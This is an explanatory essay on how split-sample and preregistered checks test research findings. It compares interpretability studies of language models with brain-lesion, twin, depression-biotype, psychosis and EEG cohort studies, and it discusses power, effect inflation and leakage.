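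Of the 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and Agarwal and colleagues report all six misses, so readers can see which claims failed. The 79% pass rate is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how demanding the checks were. Many checks concerned the same models and cases, so they were not independent. If they had been, and each had an even chance of passing without any real effect, at least 23 would have passed about 0.1% of the time. Each check's pass mark is therefore more informative than the total.

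### Comparing the protection

The designs guard against different errors, and the more a test resembles the data used for discovery, the fewer errors it can expose.

| Study | Chosen first | New in the test | What the test could refute | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A cluster of layers | Probably perturbation seeds | A cluster caused by particular noise | One |
| Wei and colleagues | Layers for the intervention | 24 pairs of countries | Layers that worked only for the screening pairs | One for ordinary questions, three for paired questions |
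| Zhang and colleagues | A measure for each of two layers | Families of words | Measures tuned to the discovery families | One |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Layers, a sign direction and pass marks | 2,253 solutions | Effects below the stated minimum | Five |

Wei, Zhang and Agarwal and their colleagues all fixed their choices before testing them on new material. Setting a pass mark and testing against the smallest effect that matters both help researchers avoid counting a weak effect as a success.

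Any sufficiently large disturbance will change some of a model's answers, so the share of changed answers needs a baseline other than zero. Disturbances of the same size in random directions provide one, and the studies by Wei and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues both use them. The artificial families in HiPACE provide a similar baseline for a correlation. A researcher can build such controls into the two-half rule by defining the effect as the difference in outcome between the real and random interventions and requiring the interval for that difference to exclude zero in each half.

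A result from one model may not hold in others, even if the study uses controls and pass marks. A study of Llama alone could have concluded that locating a decision makes it possible to change it, however the cases were split, whereas a study of Phi-4 alone would have suggested the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues found a usable direction in four of five models. Even if those five were a random sample of language models, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of models in which the method works would run from 38% to 96%.

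## Studies of patient cohorts

Adding stroke patients to a study is slower than running more perturbation seeds, because patients have to be recruited one at a time. PLORAS, a British research database of stroke survivors, took from 2003 to 2016 to gather 363 people suitable for one study of speech. All were right-handed native English speakers with damage to the left side of the brain, but they still differed far more than prompts from a template do. Among the 360 kept in the study, lesions ranged from 1.5 to 386 cm³ and the time since the stroke ranged from about two months to 36 years. Even the most commonly damaged spot was intact in 145 of them. There is seldom a second cohort with the same tests and scans, so researchers split the one they have.

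Few patients in a cohort have damage to any one spot in the brain, and splitting the cohort leaves even fewer in each half. The PLORAS study searched only spots with damage in at least five patients. If each half had to meet the same minimum, a spot with damage in ten patients would stay in the search only if the split put exactly five of them in each half, which happens about a quarter of the time.

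### One stroke finding in 36,000 samples

*The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* (Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues, 2018) used the 360 patients to measure how often smaller studies would reproduce the same finding. The patients had repeated nonsense words they heard, such as "gart", as a test of articulation.

1. The researchers searched the scans point by point for places where more damage went with poorer repetition, adjusting for the size of the lesion and four other language and memory scores.
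2. They averaged the damage over the 549 points that survived a correction for multiple tests. These points covered 4.4 cm³, partly in areas that control the tongue, larynx and face. Damage there explained 11% of the variation in repetition scores, with a 95% interval from 6% to 18%.
3. They drew 6,000 random samples of 30 patients from the 360, with replacement, and tested the same region in each. They then did the same with samples of 60, 90, 120, 180 and 360.

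| Patients in each sample | Samples with a significant result (p < 0.05) | Average variation explained in the significant samples | Significant samples with an estimate above 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 26% | 85% |
| 60 | 71% | 16% | 33% |
| 90 | 88% | 13% | 20% |
| 120 | 96% | 12% | 14% |
| 180 | 99.6% | 12% | 9% |
| 360 | over 99.9% | 11% | 3% |

With 30 patients, damage had to explain about 16% of the variation for the association to be significant, so a sample that gave the correct answer of 11% could not be significant. More than half of the non-significant samples of 30 had reasonably accurate estimates, between 6% and 18%. In 5% of all samples of this size, the association was in the wrong direction.

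A stricter threshold made the inflation worse. At p < 0.001, only 4% of the samples of 30 gave a significant result, and in these the damage explained 45% of the variation on average, four times the full-sample figure. Large samples have a different problem, because even very weak effects can be significant. Some samples of 180 gave a significant result when the damage explained only 2% of the variation.

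These figures can be used to estimate the chance that both halves of a cohort cut in half will give significant results. If the halves are independent, this is the square of the chance for one half.

| Patients in the cohort | One half significant | Both halves significant | Full cohort significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 14% | 71% |
| 120 | 71% | 51% | 96% |
| 180 | 88% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 360 | 99.6% | 99% | over 99.9% |

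In a cohort of 60, the halves would agree in sign about 90% of the time but would both be significant only 14% of the time. A researcher would need about 190 patients for an 80% chance of a significant result in both halves, compared with about 75 for an ordinary test on the full sample.

Even these estimates are optimistic for a study that uses its discovery half to find the region. Every resample tested a region that the researchers had already located using all 360 patients, whereas a discovery half of 30 patients might well yield a different region. The 11% may also be too high, because the researchers used the same patients to choose the region and to measure the effect. Lorca-Puls and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a smaller true effect would make small samples even less reliable.

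### Five ways to use a split

Other researchers have split cohorts of 38 to 801 people, with very different standards for what counts as a replication. *Altered regional activity and inter-regional functional connectivity in psychogenic non-epileptic seizures* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 healthy people with 18 patients whose seizures looked epileptic but lacked the electrical discharges of epilepsy. *Whole-cortex mapping of common genetic influences on depression* (Hatoum, Reineberg and colleagues, 2019) studied 258 pairs of twins from the general population. It looked for places in the brain's cortex where genes that affect its thickness also affect both depressive symptoms and callousness.

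Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, sorted 801 people into six groups, or biotypes, by their brain activity. Ji, Helmer and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping brain-behavior space relationships along the psychosis spectrum*, related symptoms to brain connectivity in 436 people with psychosis. Peck, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and non-spectral EEG measures in the prediction of working memory*, recorded the brain's electrical activity in 200 adults and used it to predict memory and psychiatric symptoms.

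| Study | Use of the split | What counted as replication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Regional activity in 9 patients and 10 controls, connectivity in the other half | A pattern similar to the full sample's, judged by eye for connectivity | 4 of 6 connectivity patterns, and "most" regional findings |
| Hatoum and colleagues | Whole analysis in halves of 132 and 126 families | Overlapping significant clusters in both halves and the full sample | 2 of 10 clusters |
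| Tozzi and colleagues | Biotypes formed in one half, people in the other half assigned to them | Significance in the full sample and both halves | 5 of 23 differences in symptoms or behaviour |
| Ji and colleagues | 1,000 random splits | Similar maps of coefficients in the two halves | Maps for single symptom scores replicated, a multivariate solution did not |
| Peck and colleagues | Models built on 100 people and tested on the other 100 | Successful prediction in the second 100 | 2 of 3 kinds of outcome |

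Peck and colleagues come closest to using the two-half rule sequentially. In the first three studies, the researchers began with findings from the whole sample and then looked for them in the halves, so they had already used both halves to choose what to test.

### Why full-sample significance adds little

An effect that passes a significance test in both halves must have a full-sample z of at least 2.77, so it will also be significant in the full sample. Tozzi and colleagues used a one-sided test in the second half, which lowers this minimum only to 2.55. Requiring significance in the full sample as well can reject a result only if the analysis changes between the halves and the full sample, for example because it produces different groups.

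Retesting a full-sample finding in two halves of the same sample amounts to a stricter full-sample test with some added randomness from the split. Most false positives only just reach significance, and a split will reject those. But a search across thousands of points in the brain can produce a much stronger false positive. One with a full-sample z of 4.4 would pass in both halves in about nine out of ten random splits.

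Comparing only one half with the full sample is an even weaker test. Li and colleagues reran their analysis of regional activity in one half and their analysis of connectivity in the other, so they never compared the two halves on the same measure. A false positive with a full-sample z of 3 would have the same sign in a random half 99.9% of the time and be significant there 59% of the time. Finding four of six patterns again is therefore weak evidence that the patterns are real, especially since Li and colleagues judged the similarity by eye.

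They also found that patients with stronger connectivity between two regions, one involved in movement and one in emotion, had more frequent seizures. The correlation was 0.577 in the 18 patients, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.82. Their reproducibility checks covered the differences between patients and controls but not this correlation. Splitting the patients in half could hardly have helped, because even a correlation of 0.577 would not be significant with nine patients.

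### Two clusters out of ten

A replication rule can become demanding when each finding combines several results, as in the twin study by Hatoum and colleagues. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can compare the two kinds to estimate how much of the link between cortical thickness and a trait is genetic. Hatoum and colleagues mapped this genetic link across the cortex for depressive symptoms and for callousness, and found ten clusters where the two maps overlapped.

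They then divided the sample by family, which kept twins together, and repeated the whole analysis in each half. Two clusters passed, both in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and self-control. The three largest clusters failed, and one of the two that passed was among the smallest.

A cluster passed only if it showed a genetic link with both traits in both halves, which makes four tests. If each test had a 70% chance of detecting a real link and the tests were independent, a real cluster would pass only 24% of the time. The eight failures are therefore only weak evidence that those clusters are not real.

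However, Hatoum and colleagues used all ten clusters to interpret their findings. They looked up which mental functions earlier brain-imaging studies had associated with each location, and the most common terms were "theory of mind" (understanding other people's thoughts), "inhibit" and "pain". They also used the ten clusters to study the activity of genes linked to depression, and this analysis pointed to genes involved in calcium channels. Most of the evidence for these interpretations thus comes from clusters that had not met the researchers' own standard for high confidence.

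### Six biotypes and 23 differences

Tozzi and colleagues scanned people at rest and while they looked at emotional faces or held back a response. They calculated 41 measures of brain activity and connectivity for each person, then applied a clustering algorithm to these measures to form six biotypes of 15 to 258 people. They then compared each biotype with everyone else on ten symptoms and 15 measures of performance on computer tests.

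That makes up to 150 comparisons. At the 5% level, seven or eight would be significant by chance, and the researchers found 23. To check these, they formed new biotypes from a random half of the sample, assigned each person in the other half to the biotype with the average brain profile most like their own, and tested the differences in each half.

Five differences passed in both halves. Four concerned the largest biotype, whose members had an overactive cognitive control circuit. They reported more negative mood and more anxiety, and made more errors on two computer tests. The fifth was a faster response time in a biotype with weak connectivity in the attention circuit. If no biotype differed from the rest, about one comparison in 400 would pass, so 150 comparisons would produce 0.4 passes on average. Some of the five differences are therefore probably real.

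The researchers also report that the biotypes' brain profiles replicated in the second half, but this is much weaker evidence. They assigned people to biotypes by how closely their brain measures matched each biotype's average, so each group was bound to resemble that average. Even random measurements would produce some agreement. The differences in symptoms and performance don't have this problem because the researchers used neither to form the biotypes.

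The 18 failures may have occurred because the differences were too weak to show up in half the sample, or because the new biotypes contain different kinds of people from the originals. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because leaving out a random 20% of participants changed the groups considerably. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings from about 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.35 for the six biotypes when 20% of participants were left out.

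The paper's discussion describes slower emotional and attentional responses in one biotype as replicated in the split-half analysis, but the results list no split-half replication for that biotype. One of these, slower identification of sad faces, passed a different check that held out one of the four original studies.

### Leaving out one patient

After their split, Li and colleagues argued that halving the sample had reduced statistical power too much, and then ran a leave-one-out check. They removed one patient, compared the remaining 17 with all 20 controls, and repeated this for each of the 18 patients. The 18 maps resembled the full-sample map, and the researchers concluded that their findings were highly reproducible.

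The maps could hardly have differed, because any two of them share 16 of their 17 patients and all 20 controls. Even if patients and controls did not differ, the estimated differences in any two of these samples would correlate at about 0.97. Removing a patient who is one standard deviation from the average shifts the estimate by less than a fifth of its standard error. A false positive with a z of 3 in the full sample would therefore usually stay significant at the 5% level in all 18 comparisons.

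Leave-one-out analysis reuses nearly the whole sample each time, so it avoids the loss of power that comes from splitting the sample in half, but it adds little evidence. It does show whether a result depends on one unusual patient, and a result that disappears when one patient is removed should be rejected. But 18 successful leave-one-out runs do not count as even one replication.

When Tozzi and colleagues left out one participant at a time, the adjusted Rand index for the biotypes stayed above 0.75, but it was 0.35 when they left out 20%. They describe both results as good stability. A high index is almost guaranteed when 800 of 801 participants are the same, and the 0.35 suggests that many people would belong to a different biotype if the study had recruited a somewhat different sample.

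Leave-one-out becomes a harder test when the researcher uses the remaining patients to predict something about the one left out. Each prediction is then tested on new data, although the models are still fitted to almost the same patients. Ji and colleagues used this version and found a problem that other checks had missed.

### A multivariate solution that did not replicate

Ji and colleagues reduced 36 measures of symptoms and cognition to five scores, which together captured about half of the variation between patients. One score, for example, separated patients with delusions and hallucinations from those with social withdrawal and blunted emotion. The researchers then divided the brain into 718 areas and calculated how strongly each score was related to each area's average connectivity with the rest of the brain, producing a map of 718 coefficients for each score.

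They randomly split the 436 patients in half 1,000 times and compared the maps from the two halves each time. The map for general functioning was extremely consistent. The map for the delusions–withdrawal score was less consistent, but still well above chance. This comparison measures overall consistency and sets no threshold for individual areas, so two maps can match closely even if no single area is significant in both halves. All 1,000 splits reuse the same patients, so adding more splits would not strengthen the evidence.

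The researchers also tried canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of brain measures and the weighted sum of symptom scores that correlate most highly. With 180 brain measures and the five symptom scores, this gave five pairs of weighted sums, all significant in a permutation test. The solution also seemed robust when they left out one of the six recruitment sites or a random fraction of the patients.

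When Ji and colleagues ran the analysis separately in two halves of the sample, the weights did not match, and those for the brain measures were especially unstable. They suggest that the earlier checks succeeded because those checks relied on weights from the full sample. The patients left out had already influenced those weights, which is a form of leakage.

Such a method can easily overfit. Even if 180 brain measures had no relation to a symptom score, fitting them all to it would appear to explain about 41% of the score's variation in 436 patients, and 83% in a half of 218. The smaller size of the halves must therefore account for some of the mismatch. But the leave-one-out predictions used 435 patients and also failed, because removing one person changed the solution so much that it did not apply to that person. Ji and colleagues calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with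 this many measures would take at least 8,145 patients, almost 19 times as many as they had.

In a smaller study, leaving out one site might well have been the only check, and the multivariate solution would have looked reliable.

### Models frozen before the second half

Peck and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people remembered the positions of dots, recognised faces, or responded only to certain sequences of patterns. Three-quarters of the 200 participants were seeking help for their mental health. For each task, the researchers trained separate ridge regression models on the stages of taking in information, holding it in memory and responding. Ridge regression limits overfitting by shrinking the weights given to overlapping measures.

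The researchers developed the models on 100 people using cross-validation and tested only the significant ones on the other 100. In the first half, activity during the dot-position task best predicted working memory capacity, activity during the sequence task predicted how much response times varied, and activity during the face task predicted psychiatric symptoms. No model reliably predicted accuracy on the tasks. In the second half, the models still predicted memory capacity and variability in response times, but not psychiatric symptoms.

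Without the second half, the study would have reported three successes, each with a different task, and an appealing explanation for why each task suited its outcome. Cross-validation within the first 100 people did not prevent this, because choosing the best of many models by their cross-validated results still favours models that did well by chance.

The failure does not rule out a weak relationship with symptoms. If a model's predictions had a true correlation of 0.2 with people's scores, a test on 100 people would detect it only about half the time. Also, although the second half of the data was new to the models, it may not have been new to the researchers, because earlier reports had already analysed more conventional measures of brain activity in the same 200 people.

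### From an internal split to another cohort

A second cohort can reveal disagreements that a split would miss. Two earlier studies had linked difficulty with articulation to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain. The region that Lorca-Puls and colleagues found did not include this gyrus, even though many of their patients had damage there. Lorca-Puls and colleagues do not try to determine whether they missed a real effect or the earlier studies reported a false one. Splitting the PLORAS patients would not answer that question, since both halves had the same articulation test and statistical adjustments.

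Tozzi and colleagues had 801 participants from four studies with different kinds of recruitment, so they could also test their findings across studies. They formed biotypes from three studies, assigned people in the fourth to those biotypes, and tested the differences in both parts. Four of the 23 differences passed. The rule was lenient in that a difference had to pass for only one of the four possible choices of held-out study. Only two differences passed both this check and the random split. They concerned the largest biotype, whose members reported more anxiety and more often failed to respond to targets in a test of sustained attention.

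The findings with the most obvious medical use had neither check. In the largest biotype, 64% of those who took the antidepressant venlafaxine responded to it, a better result than in the other biotypes. Another biotype responded better than the rest to a behavioural therapy. Only 250 participants had completed a treatment trial, and nine out of ten comparisons involved fewer than ten people, too few to split. Tozzi and colleagues advise caution until new samples confirm these results. Few existing cohorts could be used to confirm them, because the brain-scanning tasks are not widely available.

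Ji and colleagues followed their internal splits with a test in an independent sample. They had developed a way to select patients whose brain connectivity matched their symptoms, with the eventual aim of choosing treatments. The method first selected patients with an extreme score on one of the five symptom scales, then kept those whose connectivity was similar enough to the map for that scale. For the delusions–withdrawal scale, the researchers compared only the 39 brain areas that had worked best in the original 436 patients. Scores and connectivity in those areas had a correlation of 0.36, which is probably too high because the researchers chose the number of areas to maximise it.

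Ji and colleagues then applied the method to the new patients, who also had a range of diagnoses, and report consistent results. They describe two of these patients in detail, one with a high score on this scale and one with a low score. In both, connectivity differed from the average in the direction the original map predicted. This supports the selection method but does not show that a new cohort would produce the same map. No patient in the new sample met the criteria for the fifth scale, agitation and excitement, so they illustrated it with two of the original patients.
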